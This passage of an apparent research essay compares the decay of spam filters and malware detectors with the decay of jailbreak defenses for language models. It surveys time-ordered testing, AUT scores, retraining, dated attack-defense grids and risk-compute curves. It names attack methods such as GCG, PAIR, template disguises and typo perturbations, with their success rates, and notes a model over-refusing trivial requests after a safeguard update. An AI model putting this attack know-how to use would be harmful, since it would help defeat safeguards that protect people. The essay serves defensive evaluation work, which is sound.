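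In the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, a frozen filter stopped catching any spam after a single move by the spammer. Their simulated spammer knew exactly how the filter worked, whereas real spammers were unlikely to study a filter trained on one person's mail. How long a frozen defense lasts depends heavily on whether anyone is trying to break that specific defense.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack also found that the text of messages went out of date faster than the headers, which record how a message was sent. A filter that used only headers did nearly as well as one that used everything. They suggest that spammers changed their wording more than their delivery networks, which consisted largely of hijacked computers.

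This helps explain why sender reputation, which judges a message partly by what its source has sent before, is useful. A spammer can rewrite an advertisement in seconds, but has to find or hijack new machines to replace blocked ones. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster studied the sources of more than 10 million spams over 18 months and compared them with blacklists of known senders. The TREC tests could not measure this kind of defense because their rules barred filters from using the network. Cutting off a source can also reduce spam directly. Spam to one of the two people studied by Martins da Cruz and Cormack dropped abruptly in 2008, when McColo, a company that hosted spammers' servers, lost its internet connection.

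Large email services now combine constant retraining with sender reputation and checks that a message really comes from its claimed source. Google reported in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. The company was describing its own product and did not explain how it counted the messages it missed. Still, email has remained useful through decades of attacks. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) examined 15 years of archived spam and concluded that spam was becoming more erratic, not dying out.

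### What carries over to jailbreaks

The spam record supports updating defenses against jailbreaks and keeping protection against old attacks after they become rare. However, when Martins da Cruz and Cormack first combined new spam with old legitimate mail in the training data, the filter learned to treat recent dates and server details as signs of spam, and began blocking far more legitimate messages. A jailbreak filter trained on this month's attacks and last year's ordinary conversations could likewise block ordinary conversations because they look recent.

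But spam filters get a steady supply of fresh, labeled examples, which jailbreak defenses mostly lack. Spam makes money only in bulk, so spammers have to send their messages to huge numbers of people, many of whom will report them. Someone who succeeds with a jailbreak wanted the answer and has no reason to report it. The victim of a prompt injection has a reason to report it but may never notice it. Developers therefore have to find many successful attacks themselves before they can patch the model or retrain a filter.

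Misses also matter more for jailbreaks than for spam. If Gmail's figures are right, up to about 15 million unwanted messages a day could still be getting through, and people put up with this because most of the messages do little harm. A single jailbreak that produces usable instructions for a weapon may be enough to cause serious harm.

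## What malware detection learned about decay

Antivirus developers have much the same problem as spam filter developers, because malware keeps changing after they release a detector. Researchers call this concept drift, meaning that the data a classifier receives changes over time and its training goes out of date. Malware researchers have measured how fast detectors decay and found that the usual way of testing them hides the decay almost completely.

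### Testing in time order

In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues examined why published Android malware detectors scored so high. They collected 129,728 apps dating from January 2014 to December 2016, of which 12,735 were malware. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a public service that runs a file through many antivirus programs. An app counted as malware if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three programs.

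The study tested three classifiers. Drebin adds up a weight for each of an app's features, such as the permissions it requests. MaMaDroid classifies apps by which of their functions call which others. The third is a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malware, with recall, the share of all malware that the classifier flags:

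F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers usually tested such classifiers by cross-validation. They shuffled the apps, split them into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, then repeated this until every part had been the test set. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling puts some members of nearly every family into the training data, including families that appeared later than many of the test apps. In real use, a detector has to classify apps from new families before it has trained on any of their members.

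Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
- The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must date from the same period. Otherwise the classifier may only learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by which version of Android's functions they use.
- The share of malware in the test data must match the share in real use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers settled on 10%.

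The table shows F1 when the researchers kept or broke these rules. The percentages are the share of malware in both the training and the test data.

| How they split the data | Drebin, 10% | MaMaDroid, 10% | Drebin, 90% | MaMaDroid, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
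| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, training on older apps and testing on newer ones cut Drebin's score from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32. Over the two test years, Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps, more than half of all the malicious apps tested, and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones. Drift may not explain the whole drop, because the classifiers in the last row also trained on only one year of apps, while those in cross-validation trained on nine tenths of the apps from all three years.

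When 90% of the apps are malware, the drop almost disappears, but only because F1 is then nearly useless. A program that flagged every app would have a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware.

### Area under time

One score for two years does not reveal how quickly a classifier decayed. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculated F1 for each month separately and combined the results into a measure they called area under time, or AUT:

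AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f is the performance measure, N is the number of test periods and f(xₖ) is the classifier's performance in period k. The formula averages the performance in each pair of neighboring periods, then averages the results. A classifier that was perfect in every period would score 1.

Suppose a classifier has an F1 of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive months. The averages of neighboring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, so its AUT is 2.10/3, or 0.70. A classifier that stayed at 0.70 would have the same AUT. A developer who retrains every two months should prefer the classifier that starts at 0.9, while one who can rarely update should prefer the steady one. AUT is therefore best read alongside the monthly scores.

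Over 24 months, the neural network had an AUT of 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32, although Drebin was ahead of the neural network for the first few months. The choice of test also affected which classifier looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest F1 in the original papers. Drebin and the neural network were about level in cross-validation with 10% malware, and the neural network was clearly ahead only in the time-ordered test.

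An AUT means little unless the tester states the measure and the length of the test, because a decaying classifier scores lower the longer the test runs. Each period also needs enough data for a stable score. Pendlebury and colleagues used one-month periods because nearly every month had at least 1,000 apps. The formula isn't specific to malware, so it can also be applied to a jailbreak defense tested against attacks with known dates.

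### Antivirus products frozen for ten days

Virus Bulletin, which publishes security research and tests antivirus products, has run a similar experiment on commercial software. Its certification test used the WildList, a list of malware known to be circulating. A product passed if it blocked every file on the list and raised no false alarms on ordinary software. In *VB RAP testing*, Hawes (2009) explains that Virus Bulletin used to finalize its test sets a few days before developers submitted their products, which gave developers time to make sure their products detected every sample.

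The RAP test ("reactive and proactive"), introduced in February 2009, added malware that developers had not had time to prepare for. Virus Bulletin gathered one set of samples first seen in each of the three weeks before the submission deadline, and a fourth set from the week after it. Hawes expected detection to decline slightly over the three weeks before the deadline and drop sharply in the week after. Trial runs broadly showed this pattern, but with many exceptions, including quite a few products that did worse on the oldest samples than on those from the week before the deadline. Hawes advised readers not to rely heavily on a single round.

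By 2017 the test used five-day periods. These are some of the Windows 7 results that Grooten (2017) reported in the June *VB100 Comparative Review*:

| Product | WildList | First seen 6–10 days before the test | 1–5 days before the test | 1–5 days after the freeze | 6–10 days after the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 100% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 73.6% | 51.5% |
| Emsisoft | 99.9% | 95.1% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 51.7% |
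| K7 | 100% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 60.4% | 30.4% |
| VirIT | 100% | 36.1% | 46.7% | 30.0% | 25.1% |

The WildList is the closest equivalent here to a static attack set, and results on it poorly predicted results on the other samples. VirIT passed the certification test but blocked fewer than half of the recent samples. Emsisoft failed it because it missed nine WildList files, yet it did about as well as Bitdefender on everything else.

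The drop after the freeze has two possible causes, because the test conditions changed along with the malware. When the products scanned samples from before the test, they had the latest updates and could look files up on their developers' servers. For the later samples, Virus Bulletin installed the latest updates, disconnected the products from the internet and waited ten days. Bitdefender's fall from 92.3% to 73.6% could therefore partly come from losing those lookups. Losing them could not have caused its further fall to 51.5%, because the same disconnected product scanned both of the last two sets. Of the 30 products in the Windows 7 results, 29 did worse on the last set than on the one before it.

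These scores understate how well the products protected their users, because the test covered only file scanning. When the WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017, few products recognized the file, but many blocked it once it began to run. Grooten also notes that the small programs that download malware change constantly to get past scanners, while the malware they deliver changes much less often. This is one reason a frozen product could still block about half of the malware that appeared more than five days later.

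### Drift and deliberate evasion

Detection rates can fall even when nobody is trying to fool the detector. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) describes three ways in which malware changes. Malware writers fix bugs and add features, as other programmers do. The compilers and libraries they use also change, which alters the finished program even if their own code stays the same. They also disguise their programs, for example by compressing or encrypting them, and only this third kind of change is evasion.

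*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of a program to public scanners such as VirusTotal and keep modifying it until nothing detects it. This amounts to an adaptive attack on many products at once, before the malware reaches its first victim. Dated collections of malware therefore already contain some evasion, but the developers were evading the commercial scanners of the time, and probably not the research classifier later tested on the collection.

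Results from Saul and colleagues show how hard it is to tell evasion from ordinary change. They trained a conventional classifier on Windows programs from September 2019 and earlier, then tested it on each of the next 12 months. Its F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91. They also reported its misses separately for families that were in the training data and families that were not:

| Month | Missed, known families | Missed, new families | New families' share of malware |
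|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.6% | 50.3% | 3.4% |
| September 2020 | 15.3% | 27.0% | 15.1% |

Weighted by how common the families were, the overall miss rate rose from about 5% in October 2019 to 17% in September 2020. Known families account for roughly four fifths of that increase and new families for the rest, so the classifier decayed mainly because familiar malware had changed. Its developers may have changed it to evade detection, but they could also have altered its file size, imported functions and other features by accident during routine updates.

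Harmless software helps test whether routine updates cause the decay, because it goes through the same updates and its developers have no reason to disguise it. Kalný and colleagues describe an earlier study by Chow and colleagues, in which harmless Android apps had very little effect on a classifier's decay. This suggests that ordinary changes in software are not the main cause, at least on Android. It doesn't show that evasion is the cause, because new families of malware would produce the same result.

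Pendlebury and colleagues describe attacks designed to fool a classifier as an artificial, worst-case form of concept drift. By that reasoning, a time-ordered test falls between a static test and an adaptive one. It uses attacks the developer had not seen, but nobody searched for that particular classifier's weaknesses. Drebin scored 0.58 against malware that appeared later, and an attacker who targeted Drebin could presumably have pushed the score lower.

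Detectors also decay at different rates. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, cite an Android classifier whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. An extended version of *TESSERACT* by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) covers 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, as well as Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced. Consistent with this, the classifier tested by Saul and colleagues lost less than seven points in a year. Yet the share of malware blocked by Bitdefender, also on Windows, was 22 points lower after only five more days without updates. These figures are hard to compare because F1 and the share of malware blocked are different measures, and commercial products are built around frequent updates. Still, they show that one detector's decay rate is a poor basis for predicting another's.

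### What retraining can recover

The obvious remedy is to retrain the classifier on recent malware, but someone has to label that malware first. Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much the classifier improved with different amounts of labeling. Every month, they added some of the newest apps to the training data, choosing those the classifier was least sure about.

| Share of new apps labeled each month | Labels over two years | Drebin's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
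|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first 709 labels gave Drebin more than half of the improvement that full labeling gave it, and MaMaDroid a little under two fifths. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day by hand. At that rate, 709 labels would take about nine days and 71,988 would take about 900. Labeling more than a quarter of the apps brought almost no further benefit. Even then, Drebin's AUT stayed below the 0.91 it scored in cross-validation.

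Another option is to withhold a verdict when the classifier is unsure and send the app to a person. This raised Drebin's AUT to 0.72 but left 10,283 apps waiting for inspection. The same method lowered MaMaDroid's AUT to 0.28.

The retraining results are somewhat optimistic because the labels were more accurate than any company would have had at the time. Antivirus programs revise their verdicts, and an earlier study had found that VirusTotal's results take about a year to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly for that reason. A company that retrains every month has to use labels that are a few weeks old, and some of them will turn out to be wrong.

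Developers can also wait to retrain until the data has visibly changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested this on 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. They sorted each family by date and divided it into batches of 50. Their best drift detector learns what a typical sample in one batch looks like, then counts how many samples in the next batch are unusual. If the proportion changes by more than a set amount, the classifier is due for retraining. The detector works without labels, but retraining requires them.

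A small neural network averaged 82.5% accuracy without retraining and 96.7% when retrained on every batch. Retraining only after a drift alarm gave 94.9%, with about 65% fewer retraining rounds. The classifiers had to tell malware families apart, which is easier than telling malware from harmless apps. The researchers also chose each model's settings using the test samples, and call the accuracies an upper bound. Using the test samples this way probably exaggerates the benefit of retraining, because each newly trained model was scored on the samples used to choose its settings, while the model that was never retrained had that advantage only in the first batch.

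Regular retraining does not always keep a malware classifier accurate. Kalný and colleagues trained a new classifier every two months to separate each of six Windows malware families from harmless programs. Accuracy held at around 98% for four families, but for another, Wacatac, it dropped to 60% in the middle of the year.

Another approach is to choose features that change slowly. Saul and colleagues ran each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program does. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to turn suspicious behavior into detection rules, and discarded any rule that flagged a harmless program from the first month. Their system, Trident, takes a majority vote among these rules, Gemini's classification based on the sandbox record, and the conventional classifier.

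| Detector | Average F1 over the test months |
|---|---|
| Conventional classifier, never retrained | 0.966 |
| The same classifier, retrained monthly with labels for 1% of new samples | 0.978 |
| Trident, never retrained | 0.982 |

Trident's F1 was 0.975 both at the start and a year later. Saul and colleagues say this is because malware writers can easily change how a file looks but have more trouble changing what the program does without defeating its purpose. Some malware evades the sandbox by behaving harmlessly inside it, so Trident also keeps the conventional classifier.

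Gemini's training data postdates the malware by several years, so it may have contained information about which behavior to look for. To check, the researchers wrote new rules from malware first seen in 2026, after the training data ended. The rules caught 93.9% of other malware from 2026, compared with 94.2% in the main experiment. This result makes it less likely that Gemini had memorized the samples. The test doesn't show that rules written in 2026 would still work in 2027.

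### What carries over to jailbreaks

Jailbreak detectors decay too. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers also retrained a detector every week, using its own classifications of the new requests as labels. This cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests. The method worked as well as having people label every request.

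That is encouraging for developers who have few labels, but it depends on jailbreaks changing gradually. A detector can't reliably label attacks it doesn't recognize, and Piet and colleagues say that self-labeling fails on completely new ones. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. Their result is therefore evidence about drift, and adaptive attacks could make a detector fail much faster.

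The rules from *TESSERACT* apply to jailbreaks with little change. Jailbreaks come in families of similar prompts, as malware does, so a random split would let a detector train on later variants of the attacks in its test. Spam filters went wrong when they learned from new spam and old legitimate mail, so the harmless requests should date from the same months as the jailbreaks. The share of attacks in the test also affects precision and F1. If one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a filter that caught 99% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other requests would raise about ten false alarms for each jailbreak it caught. About one in six requests in Piet and colleagues' data is a jailbreak, but they avoid this problem by reporting misses at a fixed rate of false alarms.

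Malware researchers can wait a year for antivirus programs to agree on a label, whereas a developer can test a suspected jailbreak immediately by running it. Piet and colleagues automated this test by separating the suspected jailbreak from its harmful question, attaching it to other harmful questions and checking whether a model answered them. The method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless requests. It was less accurate than the retrained detector but found some unfamiliar attacks that the detector had missed. It only shows whether a jailbreak works on the model used for the check, and it relies on a judge that can make mistakes.

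Dates are less certain for jailbreaks than for malware. A Windows program usually records when its author compiled it, and VirusTotal records when somebody first submitted it. Even so, Kalný and colleagues discarded about 10% of their samples because the two dates were inconsistent. A jailbreak is just text and has no built-in date. Piet and colleagues dated many of theirs from archived copies of a website where people shared jailbreaks, which shows when an attack became public but not when people started using it. If a developer had already found an attack in its logs and trained against it before anyone posted it, a test would count it as a new attack that the defense had stopped, making the defense appear to last longer than it does.

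Attackers can also change a jailbreak more freely than a piece of malware. Malware has to run on the victim's computer and do something useful for its author, which limits how much its behavior can change. A jailbreak can be any text that gets the model to comply. The harmful answer is more constrained, since it has to contain information the attacker can use, so filters that check a model's answers might decay more slowly than filters that check requests. However, attackers can ask for answers in disguised form, and none of these studies compared the two kinds of filter.

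## Testing with dated attacks and defenses

Biologists test hosts against parasites from the past, present and future to find out which side is changing. Researchers can do the same with jailbreaks if they keep old defenses usable and know when each attack appeared. The results form a grid with a row for each version of the defense and a column for each year's attacks.

### How to build the grid

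The tester dates each attack by its first known appearance, which might be in a forum post, a paper or a company's logs. The date it was added to a benchmark can be misleading. The defense in *Blind, Not Weak* was implemented on May 31, 2026, and the researchers added four more attacks to their tests in mid-July, but these attacks came from existing research. All four also delivered the request through an image, while most of the earlier attacks used text. The researchers compared them with two earlier image attacks and concluded that the use of images, not the date, explained the difference in results. A tester should therefore record each attack's type as well as its date.

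Freezing a defense means saving everything that affects the answer, including the model, filters, any defensive prompt and settings. The tester then runs every year's attacks against every saved version, using the same harmful goals in every test.

Testers can replay an old attack's original prompts, which shows whether a defense still stops them, or rerun the method that produced them, which generates new prompts for each defense. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) makes rerunning easier by turning published papers into working code, and it reports results for 30 attacks run this way against ten models. If a method uses a helper model to write prompts, testers should keep that model the same, because a 2023 method may become much stronger with a 2026 helper.

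The judge also has to stay the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the same eight attacks had an average ASR of 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8% depending on the scoring procedure, and their ranking also changed. Even upgrading the model behind a judge can distort the results. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested StrongREJECT, a strict scoring method, on 330 human-labeled responses. With GPT-5.1 as the judge model, the most capable of the four tested, StrongREJECT no longer identified any of the successful jailbreaks. A tester who wants to switch to a better judge should save all the old responses and rescore them with it.

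Finally, testers need to measure how often each version refuses harmless requests, including ones that look like attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial filter made by the security company Sangfor. Its original version caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. A later version caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and flagged only 1.7% of the harmless ones. A tester who measured only missed attacks would have seen almost no improvement.

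### An invented grid

Suppose a company has kept its defenses from three years and tests each one against attacks from all three years. Each figure is the share of harmful goals for which an attack succeeds.

| | 2024 attacks | 2025 attacks | 2026 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 defense | 5% | 40% | 70% |
| 2025 defense | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 2026 defense | 1% | 3% | 8% |

If the company had only the 2024 attacks, it would see attack success rates fall steadily, from 5% to 2% to 1%. Testing each defense only against attacks from the same year would give 5%, 6% and 8%, which suggests no progress and perhaps a slight decline, though with 200 goals per cell the difference between 5% and 8% could be due to chance. The 2026 attacks succeed 70% of the time against the oldest defense and 8% against the newest, so the defenses did improve a great deal. Attackers improved by about as much, which is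 why the same-year figures barely changed.

The first row shows how the 2024 defense eroded. It blocked 95% of attacks from its own year, then 60% and 30%. The area under time, which averages performance over successive periods, is

AUT = ½ × [(0.95 + 0.60)/2 + (0.60 + 0.30)/2] ≈ 0.61

The 2025 defense's ASR rose by 39 percentage points in its first year, compared with 35 for the 2024 defense. The company therefore has no reason to expect the 2026 defense's ASR to stay at 8% in 2027, even though that defense is the best of the three.

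The newer defenses also kept their resistance to old attacks. If the 2026 defense had scored 30% against the 2024 attacks, the company would know it had lost some protection, as happens in fluctuating selection. The grid would still be misleading if the newest defense had got its low scores by refusing many more harmless requests.

### Dated evidence from language models

The earliest large study of this kind followed GPT-3.5 through 2023. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites over about a year. They tested 55 of them, taken from the 11 largest groups of similar prompts, on three dated versions of the model. They used 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's policy restricted and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeeded.

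| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak prompt | Average of the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the model often readily answered questions on topics such as political lobbying and legal advice. By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak prompt added than the same question asked plainly. The prompts that had stopped working also made it refuse to say what 1 + 1 is. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves.

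Small changes to the wording undid much of the improvement. Random typos in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's attack success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The November version was better at stopping the prompts people had already shared, but the replay test overstated how much harder it had become to jailbreak.

A newer model may also do well on old attacks because those attacks suit it poorly. Huang and colleagues came close to a full grid by testing 11 attack methods, ordered by publication date, on 12 Llama and GPT models, ordered by release date. They used the same 60 questions and the same judge throughout. ASR generally fell on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. But they generated the prompts using Llama 2 7B Chat or GPT-4o mini and gave the same prompts to every model. Jain and colleagues found that inputs that succeed on one model often fail on others, so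 some of the decline may reflect poor transfer instead of better safety training. Some small models also had a low ASR because they couldn't follow the attacks' complicated instructions.

A newer version of a model can be easier to break than the one before it, even with a simple attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a single persuasive rewrite of the request succeeded 3.00% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1.

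Sangfor's filter provides evidence about how old defenses perform against new threats. The company deployed the original version in March 2026 and then produced six updates, each in response to a threat that the current version had missed in customers' traffic. Three were jailbreak techniques (classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical symbols) and three were harmful topics that the filter had not covered. The table lists the threats in order of arrival and shows F1, a score lowered by both missed threats and false alarms, for the original version and every second update.

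| Filter version | 1. Classical Chinese | 2. Territorial misinformation | 3. Physical-harm misinformation | 4. Gambling | 5. Role-play | 6. Mathematical symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 22 | 61 | 52 | 84 | 58 |
| Update 2 | 96 | 99 | 70 | 55 | 85 | 63 |
| Update 4 | 95 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 87 | 67 |
| Update 6 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 |

Training on one threat did little to prepare the filter for the next. Its score on mathematical symbols rose only from 58 to 69 over the first five updates, then reached 97 once Ming and colleagues trained it on that technique. The filter also stayed resistant to earlier threats, because they retrained it each time on examples of every threat so far. This supports the idea that, at least over three months, developers can avoid the cycles found in some parasites and hosts.

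The scores before training are low partly because Sangfor responded only to threats that its filter had missed. The test examples also stayed the same from version to version, so the grid does not show whether attackers found ways around the updates. Even so, it shows much more change than six general safety benchmarks, on which the filter's scores moved by about three points or less between the original version and the last update.

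A defense might do better against future attacks if those attacks reuse old techniques. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* explores this by training on older attacks and testing on later ones. According to *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it breaks jailbreaks down into reusable components and uses them to describe attacks it has not seen. If most new jailbreaks recombine familiar components, training on a wide range of combinations could protect a model against some unpublished attacks. It would offer less protection against attacks that use a new technique.

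### Benchmarks that regenerate their attacks

Some benchmarks replace their attack prompts regularly so that developers can't just train on them. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark from 200 harmful goals in HarmBench. For single-message attacks, they rewrote the goals using four published methods, with four small open models as practice targets. They then kept the 500 prompts that worked on the most practice targets and ran them on other models. Running the process again produces a new set of prompts.

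When the researchers made a second set that shared no prompts with the first, ten test models stayed in nearly the same order, with 41 of the 45 possible pairs ranked the same way. The attack success rate depended heavily on how they selected the prompts, averaging 81.8% with the 500 most successful prompts and 53.1% with 500 drawn at random from the same pool.

Regeneration changes the wording of the attacks, but the goals, attack methods, practice targets and judge stay the same unless someone replaces them. A model trained to resist the four attack methods could do well on every new set and still be vulnerable to a fifth method. Adding methods and practice targets made the benchmark more effective in the researchers' tests, but someone has to find and add them. The benchmark also doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, and its developers say it doesn't replace red-teaming.

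Other benchmarks change more than the wording. *MobileJailBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, adapts its attacks within each release and adds tasks between releases that target weaknesses found earlier. *SSP-Bench* (2026) uses a panel of stronger and weaker models to adjust the difficulty of its prompts, because a prompt that every model refuses doesn't help rank them. But average ASR may stay level while models improve, because each new edition is harder.

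*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes that security benchmarks work like a consumer price index, with a basket of tasks that changes as real systems change. Statisticians can link an old basket of goods to a new one by pricing both in the same period. Benchmark developers could likewise run the same frozen defenses on the old and new editions of a benchmark. Any consistent difference in those defenses' scores would come from the benchmark, and the developers could account for it when comparing newer models.

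### Problems with dated tests

Outside researchers can't rerun a hosted model after the company withdraws it. If they saved its responses, they can rescore them with a new judge but can't try new attacks. They can keep testing models that anyone can download, but those may lack the filters of a commercial service. The company could keep its retired systems and publish how they perform against each year's attacks.

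Many good attacks are never published, or are published only after a long delay. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Some came from Anthropic's bug bounty program and others from government institutes. A grid of only public attacks may therefore underestimate what skilled attackers could do in a given year. Companies could add privately reported attacks to their own grids under the date they received them.

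Old attacks also leak into training data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this problem in coding benchmarks, where a company may have had private access to material before its public date, and later models can train on any tasks a benchmark releases. In the invented grid, the 2026 defense may have a 1% ASR against 2024 attacks only because it recognizes those exact prompts. Rewording them, as Shen and colleagues did, would help show whether the defense's resistance extends beyond the original wording.

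Keeping the attacks secret reduces leakage but makes a benchmark harder for outsiders to check. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests combining a stable set of test items with hidden ones that change regularly, and dating each release. The latest MLCommons benchmark keeps its attacks secret but lets authorized auditors and researchers examine them (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026).

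As with malware, the grid would not be an adaptive test even if every date were correct. Ma and colleagues had an AI agent rework 47 published attacks using feedback from target models, which raised the attacks' mean ASR on those models from 18.8% to 47.3%. A tester could add a column for attacks fitted to each defense, which would show how much less often the dated attacks succeed.

### What fixed attack sets are good for

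Developers can use a fixed set to check that an update has not weakened existing defenses. If the ASR on last year's attacks jumps from 1% to 15%, the new version has lost some protection, however it performs against newer attacks. Sangfor, for example, requires each new version of its filter to score at least 95 on the latest threat and to lose no more than five points of F1 on any earlier threat.

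A poor score on a fixed set is also much more informative than a good one. Attackers can always replay old prompts, so a defense that fails against them is inadequate, and a developer can reject it without running an adaptive test.

Fixed sets are also useful for comparisons, because other researchers can give the same prompts to different models and repeat the test later. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight downloadable models, first plainly and then with jailbreaks added. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses with the jailbreaks than without them. Maple and colleagues suggest that possible reasons include errors by the judge and models refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done in November 2023. A tester could check for such refusals by attaching the same jailbreaks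 to harmless requests.

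## Measuring how much effort a break takes

An attack success rate (ASR) of 40% could mean that attackers reach 40% of their goals on the first try, or that they need a thousand tries to get that far. The adaptive ASR depends on the attack budget, so a full result is a curve of ASR against budget. A single published figure is one point on that curve, often at a budget set by the tester's resources.

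A model's score after a short attack can be a poor guide to its score after a longer one. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 image models with a search that alters each picture slightly. After 10 search steps, one model still correctly classified 60.1% of the pictures it had originally got right. After 200 steps, that figure was only 8.4%, while another model had lost just 2.0 percentage points. Across all 42 models, the score at 10 steps was almost uncorrelated with how far the score then fell (a rank correlation of −0.006). Many testers stop early because longer searches take more computing time, in this case 41 GPU hours instead of 2.

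### Risk-compute curves

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) draws such curves for jailbreaks and measures the budget in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and computing gradients adds about twice that many. The count includes the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and the judge.

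The attacker may send the target up to λ queries per goal. For each λ from 1 to 10, the researchers calculate two numbers:

- risk: the share of trials that succeed within λ queries
- compute: the average number of operations per goal, up to the first success or the λ-th query

Plotting risk against compute gives the curve. Its main summary is the compute to 50% risk, the average compute at the smallest tested λ for which at least half the trials succeed. If no tested λ reaches that rate, the value is infinite.

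The study ran three attacks on 200 HarmBench goals: GCG, which uses gradients to search for prompts; PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite them; and a template attack, which picks at random from eight ready-made ways to disguise a request. One set of targets came from Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations, with the ASR after ten queries in brackets.

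| Latest training stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Supervised training on example answers | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Training on preferences between answers | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

The model resisted all three attacks best after the supervised stage, and the two later stages undid part of that protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that the final stage rewarded correct answers without encouraging careful refusals, but they did not test either explanation.

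The ASR after ten queries already shows this decline. Compute is more useful for comparing attacks. All three attacks broke the first model every time, but GCG used about six times as much compute as the templates to reach 50% success, and about twenty times as much against the final model. A developer who tested only with GCG would greatly overestimate how much compute an attacker needs.

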